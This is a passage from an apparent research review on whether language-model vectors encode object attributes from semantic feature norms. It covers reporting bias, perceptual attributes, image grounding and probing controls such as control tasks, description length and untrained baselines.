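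Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, found a similar result with 360 words and 32 scales defined by opposites, such as soft and hard or beautiful and ugly. The words' positions along these scales in the models' hidden layers correlated highly with human ratings. But these scales cover general impressions, and a position between soft and hard is much less specific than an attribute such as *made of cotton*.

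Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, argue that good predictions do not show that a model encodes knowledge. They predicted all the McRae attributes at once from BERT's input vectors, which the layers have not yet adjusted to the context. Counting the top ten predictions for each object, they obtained an F1 of 0.25. The most their method could achieve was 0.27, the score when they predicted the norms from the norms themselves. When they shuffled the attributes so that the labels no longer made sense, the F1 was still 0.10, out of a possible 0.13. Some of the original score must therefore come from the structure of the table of labels, whatever the labels mean. Abdelhalim and colleagues go further and put the high scores down to such artefacts in general, which is hard to reconcile with their own figures, since the real attributes scored two and a half times as high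 as the shuffled ones.

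## The case that text leaves perceptual attributes out

If reporting bias mostly leaves out what people can see, hear, touch or smell, a language model should do worse on these perceptual attributes than on others, however much text it is trained on. Researchers have tested this prediction mainly by comparing fit scores across types of attribute.

### Why writers leave out what everyone can see

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used "reporting bias" more broadly, for any mismatch between how common something is in the world and how often people write about it. They took phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text. "His", "her", "my" or "your" came before "eye" or "eyes" 18.5 million times but before "spleen" 47,000 times, although nearly everyone has both. "Murdered" occurred about four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times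 as often as "was on time".

Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons why text leaves out ordinary facts. First, the philosopher Paul Grice held that speakers say as much as their listeners need and no more, so they skip what the listener already knows. If most pencils are yellow, someone might mention that a pencil is blue but would rarely mention that one is yellow. Second, people write about what interests them, so they write more about murder than about breathing. A program that learned the colours of objects by counting statements could therefore learn the unusual ones.

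But text does contain indirect evidence of obvious facts. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker has two legs, and "The tree had no branches" is worth writing only because trees usually have them. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that programs look for such sentences. Word vectors can reflect even weaker clues, such as the verbs that "shirt" shares with "sheet" and "towel".

Reporting bias applies to everything obvious, including the fact that knives cut, so it does not by itself imply that models will do worse on perceptual attributes than on others. The argument needs a second premise, that perceptual attributes also leave fewer indirect traces in text. This is plausible for colour. A knife's function determines many of the verbs near "knife", and being a fruit affects nearly everything people write about lemons. Being yellow affects much less, since people slice lemons and limes,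 squeeze them and put them in drinks in much the same way. The premise is less plausible for *has wheels*, which is also a visual attribute but determines how a thing moves and what people do with it.

### Tests on static word vectors

Rubinstein and colleagues found in 2015 that word vectors predict taxonomic properties better than attributive ones, such as colour and size. A year later, Collell and Moens found that word vectors fail to predict many visual attributes, and that vectors from computer-vision models improve the predictions. Lucy and Gauthier cite both results as precedents for their test. The first result does not show that attributes are hard to predict because they are perceptual, because taxonomic properties may be unusually easy to predict. In that case, word vectors would also predict functional attributes less well than taxonomic ones.

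Lucy and Gauthier compared all the perceptual attributes in CSLB with the functional and taxonomic ones combined. They used a bootstrap test, which randomly resamples the scores many times and computes the difference between the two groups' medians each time. The middle 95% of these differences gives a range of plausible values. A positive difference means that the non-perceptual attributes scored higher.

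| Vectors | Difference in median fit score, in points |
|---|---|
| GloVe, web text | 7.7 to 24.0 |
| word2vec, news | 7.1 to 20.6 |
| GloVe, Wikipedia and news | −1.3 to 15.7 |

The first two ranges support the hypothesis, but the third includes zero, so it is compatible with no difference. With these vectors, functional attributes scored far lower on average than perceptual ones, so any lead the combined group had came from its taxonomic attributes.

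The test also left out encyclopedic attributes, because Lucy and Gauthier considered them too mixed to count as either perceptual or non-perceptual. That was reasonable, but encyclopedic attributes had the lowest median of any type for all three sets of vectors. Adding them to the non-perceptual group would have narrowed the gap and might have reversed it.

Scores also varied widely within each type. With the web-trained GloVe vectors, *is triangular*, *is curved*, *is chewy* and *is high pitched* scored below 50 out of 100, but *has whiskers*, *is juicy* and *smells good* scored above 50. Many of the highest-scoring visual attributes name a part, such as *has legs* or *has an engine*. This pattern fits the second premise of the argument better than it fits a simple division between perceptual and other attributes, because legs and engines affect what a thing does and a curve often does not.

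Attributes that scored badly with GloVe mostly scored badly with word2vec too. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.83, although the methods and training texts were different. Lucy and Gauthier suggest that learning from neighbouring words may systematically miss some attributes, or that the labels for some attributes may be so incomplete that no vectors could match them. The dataset was too small for them to tell which explanation was right.

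Binder's ratings avoid the second problem because every word has a rating on all 65 dimensions. In *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models*, Utsumi (2018) predicted each word's ratings from its static vector, using a mapping trained on the other 534 words, and scored each dimension by the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings. Utsumi tried three kinds of vectors, two training corpora, and two kinds of mapping, one linear and one a small neural network. The best combination had a mean correlation of 0.63.

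With that combination, correlations for social, cognitive, causal and attention-related dimensions were generally above 0.7. Sensory, motor, spatial and temporal dimensions were generally harder to predict, as the hypothesis implies. But vision, pattern, shape, texture and sound were predicted about as well as the abstract dimensions, while emotions were predicted less well than social and cognitive ones. People write about their feelings a lot, so reporting bias probably doesn't explain the low scores on emotion.

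As Utsumi also notes, most of these ratings do not record an attribute's value, such as yellow for a lemon. Scores on Binder's dimensions are therefore weak evidence for or against the hypothesis.

### BERT's scores by type

Da and Kasai's median fit scores do not support the claim in their introduction that contextual representations still fail to encode some types of attributes, such as visual and perceptual properties.

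| Type | GloVe | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomic | 89.1 | 100 |
| Visual | 46.2 | 83.3 |
| Other perceptual | 49.0 | 80.0 |
| Functional | 44.4 | 78.3 |
| Encyclopedic | 38.9 | 76.2 |

Encyclopedic attributes had the lowest medians, as Da and Kasai acknowledge, and both perceptual types scored above functional attributes. BERT's scores are hard to interpret because its input sentences named the attribute, but GloVe's scores do not have this problem and rank the types in almost the same order. The differences among the four lower types are small and lack confidence intervals, so little can be concluded from them. The large gap is between taxonomic attributes and all the others, as Rubinstein and colleagues had found. This gap may explain much of Lucy and Gauthier's result, since combining taxonomic with functional attributes raises the median of the non-perceptual group.

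Da and Kasai suggest that reporting bias explains why BERT did not score perfectly on *is chewy* and *has a strong smell*. More tentatively, they suggest the same for *is a toy*, which they would have expected to be common in text. If reporting bias can explain failures on attributes that writers mention often as well as on those they leave out, it does not predict which attributes should fail.

### Objects, properties and actions

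In *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019) tested whether models can connect the properties of objects with what people do with them. They relabelled a set of McRae objects for 50 properties and labelled 1,024 photographed objects for the same properties. For the photographed objects, they also collected affordances, the actions people take with an object, such as wearing boots or lacing them up.

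A model then had to judge whether an object goes with a property, an object with an affordance, or an affordance with a property. Matching an affordance with a property requires an inference, for example that something people plug in uses electricity, or that something people pour coffee into holds liquid. Forbes and colleagues trained a small neural network on the GloVe vectors. They trained BERT on sentences such as "An accordion is squishy" and let all its weights change, so BERT's scores do not isolate what it had encoded beforehand. For comparison, an expert answered 50 randomly chosen questions per task.

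The table shows results for the photographed objects. The first figure in each cell is the F1 over all decisions together. The second is the average of separate F1 scores for each property, or for each affordance in the middle row.

| Task | GloVe | BERT | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object and property | 0.57 / 0.39 | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.61 / 0.69 |
| Object and affordance | 0.86 / 0.73 | 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.80 / 0.93 |
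| Affordance and property | 0.29 / 0.13 | 0.37 / 0.25 | 0.40 / 0.67 |

When all decisions were counted together, BERT beat the expert on the first two tasks and came close on the third. When each property or affordance counted equally, the expert did better on all three. The gap was widest on the third task, where BERT scored 0.25, slightly below the 0.26 that Forbes and colleagues got by flipping a coin. The human averages are rough because 50 questions include very few about any one property. The pattern on the first task was similar when objects were identified only by name. BERT scored 0.74 to the expert's 0.67 with all decisions counted together, and 0.67 to the expert's 0.80 with each property counted equally.

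On the third task, BERT did best on functional properties, while its scores on perceptual ones such as *is smooth* were generally lower and less consistent. This is the study's most direct support for the hypothesis. But the task tests whether a model can infer smoothness from an action, which is harder than predicting it from the name of an object. A model could fail the task and still encode that mirrors are smooth.

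Forbes and colleagues also found no correlation between how often properties and affordances occur in web text and how well BERT did on them. This isn't evidence against reporting bias, because a word's overall frequency doesn't show how often people use it to describe a particular object. For example, "yellow" is a common word even if few people write that lemons are yellow.

They concluded that such models learn only associations that someone has written down, and that better physical reasoning would require new model designs rather than more data. This conclusion went further than their results, which came from 2019 models and a single indirect task.

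### What training on images adds

If text lacks perceptual information, adding images should improve the scores for perceptual attributes in particular. Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Semantic Space by Grounding Language to Vision with Cross-Modal Contrastive Learning*, paired BERT-base with an image network. They trained the pair on about 118,000 captioned photographs, so that each caption's vectors matched its own photograph better than they matched other photographs. They then trained the model on relations between the objects in a picture, such as one being on another. Finally, they removed the image network, gave BERT single words and probed its vectors for 390 CSLB attributes.

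| Model | Attributes that were not predictable |
|---|---|
| BERT, text only | 230 of 390 |
| After training on captioned photographs | 143 of 390 |
| After further training on relations | 129 of 390 |

The text-only model failed on 59% of the attributes, and training on images reduced this to 33%. The improvement was largest for visual attributes, as the hypothesis predicts.

The figure of 230 is less informative than it looks. Zhang and colleagues used a strong L1 penalty, a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, which can push many of them to exactly zero. They do not define "predictable", but a probe whose weights were all zero would find no positives for a rare attribute. They themselves attribute the many failures partly to this penalty. They also computed F1 on the same words they used to train the final probes, so the counts do not measure how well the probes generalise.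 It is also unclear why they had only 390 attributes with at least five positives, when Lucy and Gauthier counted 775 in the same norms.

Images also helped with attributes that are not perceptual, which is a larger problem for the hypothesis. *Is clothing*, *is a vehicle* and *is a weapon* were among those that improved most within their type. Static vectors trained on text already do well on taxonomic attributes, so a lack of information in text is unlikely to explain BERT's trouble with them here. The cause may be that BERT was given isolated words. Before the training on images, the words nearest to "boat" in BERT's vectors included "skeleton", "nation" and "men" alongside "canoe" and "yacht". Afterwards, nearly all were words for boats or boating. The captions could also have contributed to the gain, because they describe visible things in words. Training BERT on the captions without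 the photographs would show how much of the gain came from the images.

A related difficulty is that Oneata and colleagues found that encoders trained only on images did about as well as language models, even on non-visual attributes. Text and images therefore seem to support many of the same predictions. If each attribute depended on the kind of experience it seems to come from, image encoders should do well on *has whiskers* and badly on functional and encyclopedic attributes. One possible reason for the overlap is that both text and images make it easy to tell animals from tools, and many attributes of all types follow from that distinction.

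Ilharco, Zellers and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Contextual Language Models for Common Ground with Visual Representations*, tested the connection between text and images directly. They trained a small network to predict a vision model's vector for part of a photograph from a language model's vector for the matching word in the caption. They trained it on 1,400 kinds of object and tested it on 200 others. The image vector closest to the prediction came from a picture of the right kind of object 84% to 90% of the time, depending on the language model, and 87% of the time with GloVe. When they trained the network on mismatched kinds, such as cats with pictures of dogs, the figure was 3%.

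Vectors learned from text must therefore share a good deal of structure with vectors learned from images. But finding the right kind of object does not require detailed information about its appearance. The network could place an unfamiliar animal near the animals it had trained on, which might be enough to distinguish it from furniture. Finding the exact photograph was much harder. In a test with 100 candidates, BERT found it 43% of the time, a model trained on both text and images 53%, and people 76%. BERT's advantage over GloVe at finding the exact photograph came from the rest of the caption, and disappeared when Ilharco and colleagues hid those words.

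### Colour as a test case

The hypothesis is most plausible for colour, which often has little effect on what people do with an object. Sommerauer and Fokkens concluded that word2vec vectors represent attributes such as *is dangerous* but not colours.

*The World of an Octopus* (2021) links such failures to reporting bias more closely than the CSLB studies do. It compares the colours that people, texts and language models associate with objects, and finds that the models' errors correlate with the reporting bias for those objects. Training on images as well as text reduced the effect of the bias but did not remove it.

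Results from larger models weaken the argument. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) report in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* that earlier studies had found that models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2 amplified reporting bias. They asked the much larger PaLM and GPT-3 for the typical colours of objects, and concluded that very large models can overcome some types of reporting bias. These models also learned from text alone, so text must contain at least some of the supposedly missing information, and the failures of smaller models need not reflect a limit of text. The experiment tested the models' answers, not their vectors.

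People who were born blind know which colours resemble each other and what colours many objects have. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) draws on such findings to argue that people probably learn some facts about the world from patterns in language, especially facts that their senses cannot supply. But blind people can also ask questions and receive explanations, which a model does not do while it trains on a fixed body of text.

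Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, examined colour words themselves, using a dataset in which 51 people had named each of 330 colour samples. Each sample has a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which greater distance means a greater perceived difference. For each of the 18 most common colour terms, they computed the average position of the samples that people had given that name. They then ranked every pair of terms by similarity, once in this space and once in the language model's vectors, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. When the words appeared in ordinary sentences, BERT's best layer reached 0.26, compared with 0.23 for the static fastText vectors. These correlations are modest, but they were statistically significant and disappeared when the colours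 were shuffled.

Abdou and colleagues also trained a linear mapping from the vectors to positions in the colour space. With BERT's vectors, it explained up to 76 percentage points more of the variation than a mapping trained on shuffled positions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the inputs were mixtures of only 18 word vectors, so a held-out shade of green would often have other greens in the training data. The mapping could learn where green belongs from those samples, even if the word vectors contained nothing about colour. Vectors made from simple counts of neighbouring words did almost as well, at 70 to 72 points, as one would expect if the mapping were learning this way.

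Their analysis of web text is also relevant to reporting bias. Colour terms that often appear in statements such as "The banana is yellow" did not match the colour space any better than others. The match was better for terms that more often modify a noun directly, and worse for those tied to fixed phrases such as "Red Army". Explicit statements of fact therefore seem less important than the argument from reporting bias assumes. But the study concerns relations between colours, not the colours of objects, and a model could place orange between red and yellow without encoding that carrots are orange.

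### Sensory and motor ratings in larger models

In *Large language models without grounding …* (2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Xu, Peng and colleagues compared human ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from much larger models made by OpenAI and Google. Agreement was highest for dimensions that do not involve the senses or movement, lower for sensory ones and lowest for motor ones. Models that had also trained on images came closer to people on dimensions related to vision.

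This supports the hypothesis better than most of the results from 2017 to 2021, because the models were far more capable and the gap followed the predicted order. However, the sensory ratings measure how strongly people experience a thing through each sense, and the motor ratings measure how much they use different parts of the body with it. Like Binder's ratings, they do not record the thing's colour or texture. A model could be wrong about how much people rely on touch when they think of sandpaper and still encode that sandpaper is rough.

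## The case that a probe score means little without a control

Sceptics question whether a fit score measures what a model's vectors encode, an assumption behind both the optimistic view and the view that text leaves out perceptual attributes. A probe is itself trained, so a high score may reflect what it learned from its training labels. The labels may also be easy to predict for some unrelated reason, or the probe may merely be using the vector to identify the word.

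Belinkov (2021) reviews these doubts in *Probing Classifiers* and argues that a probe score of, say, 87.8 is neither high nor low on its own, because it depends on the model, the model's training data, the probe and the probe's dataset. Researchers therefore need a lower bound for comparison, such as the score for always guessing the most common label, for static word vectors or for an untrained copy of the model. An upper bound, such as human performance, also helps. Belinkov concludes that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to support, but that researchers with good controls can support relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one model's vectors than from another's.

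### Random labels for words

The best-known control comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech. The probe received ELMo's vector for a word in a sentence and had to choose one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for every distinct word and gave the word that tag wherever it occurred. "Dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these assignments from text, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word goes with which tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

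selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

Networks with one and two hidden layers performed about the same. They scored about as well as the linear probe on the real tags, but they learned meaningless tags almost as well as real ones, so memorising individual words could account for much of their 97.3% accuracy. Even the linear probe memorised a lot. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the single-layer network's selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points, which suggests that it had far more capacity than the task required.

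A high control score depends on the vector as well as the probe, because the probe can apply a memorised tag only if the vector lets it recognise the word. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than one on the first (96.6 against 97.2) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so the probe has to rely more on information about parts of speech.

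*Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a prompt-based probing method that had seemed highly selective in other tests, yet it reached 74.5% on random tags. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task.

### Why the control changes its meaning for semantic norms

Hewitt and Liang's control depends on test words also appearing in the training set. They trained on 39,832 sentences, which contained most of the words in the test sentences. They point out that the highest possible score on the control task is the share of test words that occur in the training set, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

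Semantic norms have one row per object. When a researcher holds out "shirt", the training set contains no other example of it, so the share of recurring words is zero and the control cannot beat chance. Even a network with a million weights that memorised random labels for the other 596 objects would have no information about the random label of "shirt". The control therefore cannot measure how much a probe can memorise, which was its purpose. This is an inference from the two designs, not a result that Hewitt and Liang report.

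*Refit the Probe* (2026) contains a similar case. Its probes had to track, among other things, whether a running count was odd or even. For the control, the researchers shuffled labels across whole sequences, so one sequence's labels did not help predict another's. Control accuracy averaged between 0.498 and 0.502, and guessing gives 0.5. Probes with the real labels reached at least 0.9997.

For norms, selectivity therefore only subtracts a baseline. Oneata and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang for the term, but they did not train probes on random labels. They subtracted the chance score of a probe that has learned only how common the attribute is. If a share p of objects are positives and the probe answers "yes" at random at the same rate, its precision, recall and F1 are all about p. For 12 cotton objects among 597, that is 0.02.

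The correction averaged 11.4 points across Oneata and colleagues' attributes. It helps compare rare attributes with common ones, but it would not reveal that a probe is too flexible.

In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) did train probes on shuffled labels. They predicted 58 properties of words, such as concreteness and emotional tone, from the vectors of ten language models with up to 32 billion parameters. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain. Predicting the average for every word gives an R² of about 0, and worse predictions give a negative one. With shuffled labels, R² on held-out words ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, so the control never did better than predicting the average, as the argument above implies.

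Subtracting a negative control score raises a probe's selectivity. If a probe had an R² of 0.40 and its control −0.20, its selectivity would be 0.60. A control's R² falls far below zero when the regression has closely fitted the random training labels, because its predictions for new words are then erratic. The ability to memorise random labels can therefore raise a probe's selectivity here, although it lowers selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's experiment.

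Among BERT-type models, the best layer was in the last fifth of the layers in 29.7% of cases when measured by R², but in 7.4% when measured by selectivity. Tikhomirova and Wulff report both figures, which is good practice because a reader who saw only the selectivity could not tell how much of it came from the control.

Random labels are still a useful check when researchers score a probe on the objects it was trained on, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2021 and Lucy and Gauthier may have done. The control would show how many arbitrary labels the probe can reproduce.

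Reviews still repeat the original interpretation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That inference is unsafe on norm data, because a probe for *tastes good* that only detects food will keep a high score after the control score is subtracted.

### Description length

Accuracy also doesn't reflect how much a probe had to learn to achieve it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure that includes this. In their setup, a sender has the vectors and the labels, a receiver has only the vectors, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both use the same probe and it gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 0.95 takes 0.07 bits, and one with probability 0.5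 takes a full bit.

The receiver does not have a trained probe at the start, so the labels must also pay for the training. In the version that Voita and Titov call the online code, the sender divides the data into S − 1 further blocks after a first block of t₁ examples, and sends the first block without any prediction. Both sides then train the same probe on what has been sent, use it to encode the next block, retrain it on the larger set, and so on. The total length is

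L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels of block i + 1 | vectors of block i + 1)

where K is the number of possible labels and p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. The sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1.

In this invented example, 8 of the 16 objects have the attribute. Each figure in brackets is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label.

| | First 4 objects | Next 4 | Last 8 | Total |
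|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors A | 4 bits | 1.3 bits (0.80) | 0.6 bits (0.95) | 5.9 bits |
| Vectors B | 4 bits | 2.9 bits (0.60) | 0.6 bits (0.95) | 7.5 bits |
| Random labels | 4 bits | 4 bits (0.50) | 8 bits (0.50) | 16 bits |

The probes on A and B end up equally good, but the probe on B needs more examples to get there, so its code is longer.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a two-layer network. On ELMo's lowest layer, which holds a fixed vector for each word, the network was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%). However, the online code was much longer for the random tags (302,000 bits against 173,000). Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

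With semantic norms, a comparison with random labels again adds little, because random labels for new objects cannot be compressed. Comparing the code lengths of two models for the same attribute is more informative. A shorter code would mean that the probe can learn the attribute from fewer examples, which matters when there are only a dozen positive examples.

The baseline should account for how rare the attribute is. Sending 597 labels at one bit each takes 597 bits, but a code that ignores the vectors and uses only the fact that 2% of objects are cotton takes about 85. The result would also depend on the order of the objects. After an eighth of them, the probe would have seen one or two cotton objects on average, and perhaps none, so a researcher should average over many orders. A short code also doesn't rule out the food shortcut for *tastes good*, since a probe can probably learn to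 recognise food from a few examples.

### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, doubt that it makes sense to ask how much information a representation contains. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a label T and a representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

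The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For *made of cotton*, with 12 positives among 597 objects, H(T) is about 0.14 bits per object.

A theorem called the data-processing inequality limits what any model can contribute. If c is a function that computes something from R, then

I(T; c(R)) ≤ I(T; R)

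BERT computes its vectors from a sentence, and computation cannot add information, so the vectors contain at most as much information about a word's part of speech as the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different vectors, which is a safe assumption, no information is lost either, and the vectors contain exactly as much as the sentence.

The consequence is more extreme for semantic norms, which Pimentel and colleagues do not discuss. In a table of norms, the object's name determines the label. Any vector that identifies the word "shirt" therefore contains the information about whether the table lists shirts as made of cotton. GloVe's vectors contain the full 0.14 bits, and so would 300 random numbers assigned to each object. On this definition, almost any set of vectors encodes every attribute perfectly, so probing cannot reveal a difference between models.

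Pimentel and colleagues also reverse the usual advice to keep probes simple. Any real probe gives only a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound, so they recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex. They see no reason to penalise memorisation either, since learning the words of a language requires much of it.

Pimentel and colleagues compared how much information multilingual BERT and static fastText vectors contain about parts of speech in 11 languages. In English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. But BERT had the higher estimate of information in only five languages. In Turkish, its estimate was 0.13 bits lower than fastText's. The true amount can't be lower, because BERT's vector identifies the word and so contains all the information in the fastText vector. Pimentel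 and colleagues attribute such results to limited training data. The estimates therefore depended on how easily a probe could learn from the vectors, and the paper urges researchers to define this "ease of extraction" more precisely.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) offer such a definition in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their example is an encrypted message. It has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the original text does, since unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to anyone who cannot break the code.

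They therefore measure information relative to a set V of permitted predictors. Here X is the vector and Y the label. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average value of −log f(y | x) that any predictor f in V can achieve, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest value without the vector. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If the set of allowed predictors V contains every possible function, the measure equals ordinary mutual information, and Pimentel and colleagues' objection applies. If V contains only linear predictors, the measure covers only the information a linear probe could use. The data-processing inequality then no longer holds, because computation can make unusable information usable, as decryption does. A language model could do the same with the information that an object is made of cotton. Nothing in the letters of "shirt" and "towel" would help a linear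 classifier group them together, but the model's vectors for the two words may lie on the same side of a dividing plane.

This is a good reply to the claim that probing cannot distinguish between models, and it gives a reason to prefer simple probes. But the result always depends on the choice of V, so the claim "BERT encodes *made of cotton*" becomes "a linear predictor can use BERT's vectors to predict *made of cotton*".

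Limiting V to linear predictors is also not enough when there are only a few hundred objects, because a weighted sum of enough random numbers can fit almost any labels. Usable information is a property of the whole population of examples, so researchers must estimate it from a sample. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of this estimate. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many. Testing the probe on held-out objects is the remedy here too, because random vectors don't help it predict their labels.

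### Untrained models

Researchers can test whether a probe's score depends on what the model learned by replacing the model's weights with random ones and retraining the probe. Hewitt and Liang did this with an untrained network that took ELMo's word vectors as input. A linear probe on its output reached 96.3% on parts of speech, against 96.6% for ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone gives little reason to think that training added anything in that layer. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer, which Hewitt and Liang took as a sign that the untrained network's probe relied more on recognising words. On another dataset, Voita and Titov found a larger difference in code length than in accuracy. The trained model's first layer scored 97.8% and the random version 95.7%, but the code for the random version was about 50% longer.

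Like the untrained image encoder, an untrained language model preserves some information about its input, because similar inputs often produce similar outputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe could use the vectors from a BERT with completely random weights to predict, to some extent, whether a film review was positive. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found seemingly meaningful activity in a dead fish. The paper argues that researchers should routinely test their findings against randomised networks.

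A randomised baseline's score depends on which weights are randomised. Hewitt and Liang, like Voita and Titov, kept ELMo's trained word vectors, so their baselines tested only the layers above. Such a baseline would probably score well on semantic norms, since static word vectors already support many predictions. If the word vectors were random too, the score should be close to chance, except for names that share a piece, such as "strawberry" and "blueberry". *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) tests both versions. In that study, a popular method for rating the interpretability of a model's features gave trained and randomised models similar ratings.

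*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) suggests how well a random language model can score. The study searched the vectors of three models for entries that separate one group of tokens from the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84 and random ones 0.60 to 0.68. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between the input vectors that survive the random layers.

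A trained model can score about the same as an untrained one and still have learned something that the probe does not detect. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), a probe for how drug-like a molecule is scored 0.586 on a trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one, but only the trained network could generate useful molecules.

One random network is also a small sample. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that two random versions of the same model for brain recordings differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115. Oneata and colleagues give only one score for their untrained image encoder, but their trained version leads it by 35 points, which is too much to be the result of an unlucky draw. A lead of two or three points would need to be checked against several random versions.

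### Matching the control to the explanation

A control can only rule out the explanation it was built to test.

| Control | Explanation it tests | Difficulty with semantic norms |
|---|---|---|
| Random label for each word | The probe memorised words from training | Held-out objects are new, so the control stays at chance |
| Untrained model | The input and architecture are enough | The answer depends on whether the word vectors stay trained |
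| Static word vectors | Context adds nothing | The other model must not receive extra clues |
| Classifier on surface clues | Spelling, length or frequency is enough | Researchers must think of the clue |
| Labels shuffled within a category | The probe detects the category | Many categories have few positives |

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a specific shortcut. Its probes predicted which internal states from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Early states succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position as a control. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, so they had detected more than position. When probing for norms, the corresponding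 shortcut is the object's category.

*Excess Separability* (2026) adds a control for clues in the input. Its method is meant to detect whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training, by comparing the model's vectors for two sets of questions. Besides a random-label control, it requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the sets. Researchers working with norms could train a similar classifier on the spelling and frequency of object names. If names ending in "-berry" predicted much of *is juicy*, a high score from BERT's vectors would be less impressive.

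It makes sense to run more than one control, because they test different explanations. *Inside the Loop* (2026) probed small models trained to follow chains of links. Probes of an untrained model stayed within 0.008 of chance, which shows that the signal came from training. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored as high as 0.19, where chance was 0.06, and the untrained model alone would not have revealed this. The study counted a step as decodable only when selectivity reached 0.5, well above anything the shuffled labels produced.

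Controls of this kind protect against reading too much into a high score. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) points out that they do not help explain a low one, and calculates when a linear probe could detect a signal if one existed. An attribute with five positive examples might have a fit score of zero because the vectors do not encode it or because five examples are too few to learn from, and no baseline can distinguish between these explanations.

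A probe that passes controls on one dataset may still fail on another. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested linear probes that detect incorrect medical answers from a model's hidden layers. The probes worked within a dataset but did not transfer reliably to other question sets. Researchers could run a similar test for object attributes by training a probe on the CSLB norms and scoring it on objects that appear only in another set of norms, with labels from different participants.

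## Does the classifier detect the attribute or the object's category?

A probe for *has a tail* can get a high fit score just by detecting animals. Suppose, with invented counts, that a set of 600 objects includes 100 animals, and that people listed a tail for 60 of the animals and for nothing else. A probe that predicts "yes" for every animal and "no" for everything else finds all 60 positives and adds 40 false positives. Its precision is 0.60 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.75 without any information about tails.

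Subtracting the chance score, here about 0.10, would still leave the shortcut 65 points.

How much the shortcut earns depends on two shares. Let s be the share of positives that belong to the category, and q the share of the category's members that have the attribute. Answering "yes" for the whole category then has a recall of s and a precision of q, so

F1 = 2qs / (q + s)

If 90 of the 100 animals had the attribute and nothing else did, the shortcut would score 0.95. If only five animals had it, the score would be 0.10. The shortcut therefore works best for attributes that most members of a category share and few other objects have.

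### Similar objects in the training set

Leave-one-out testing makes it easy for a classifier to score well by recognizing the object's category rather than the attribute. When a researcher holds out "tangerine", the training set still contains "orange" and "lemon". Their vectors are close to that of "tangerine" and they share most of its labels, so a classifier that fits them will usually get "tangerine" right too. Random five-fold splits have much the same problem, because most of the citrus fruits remain in the training set.

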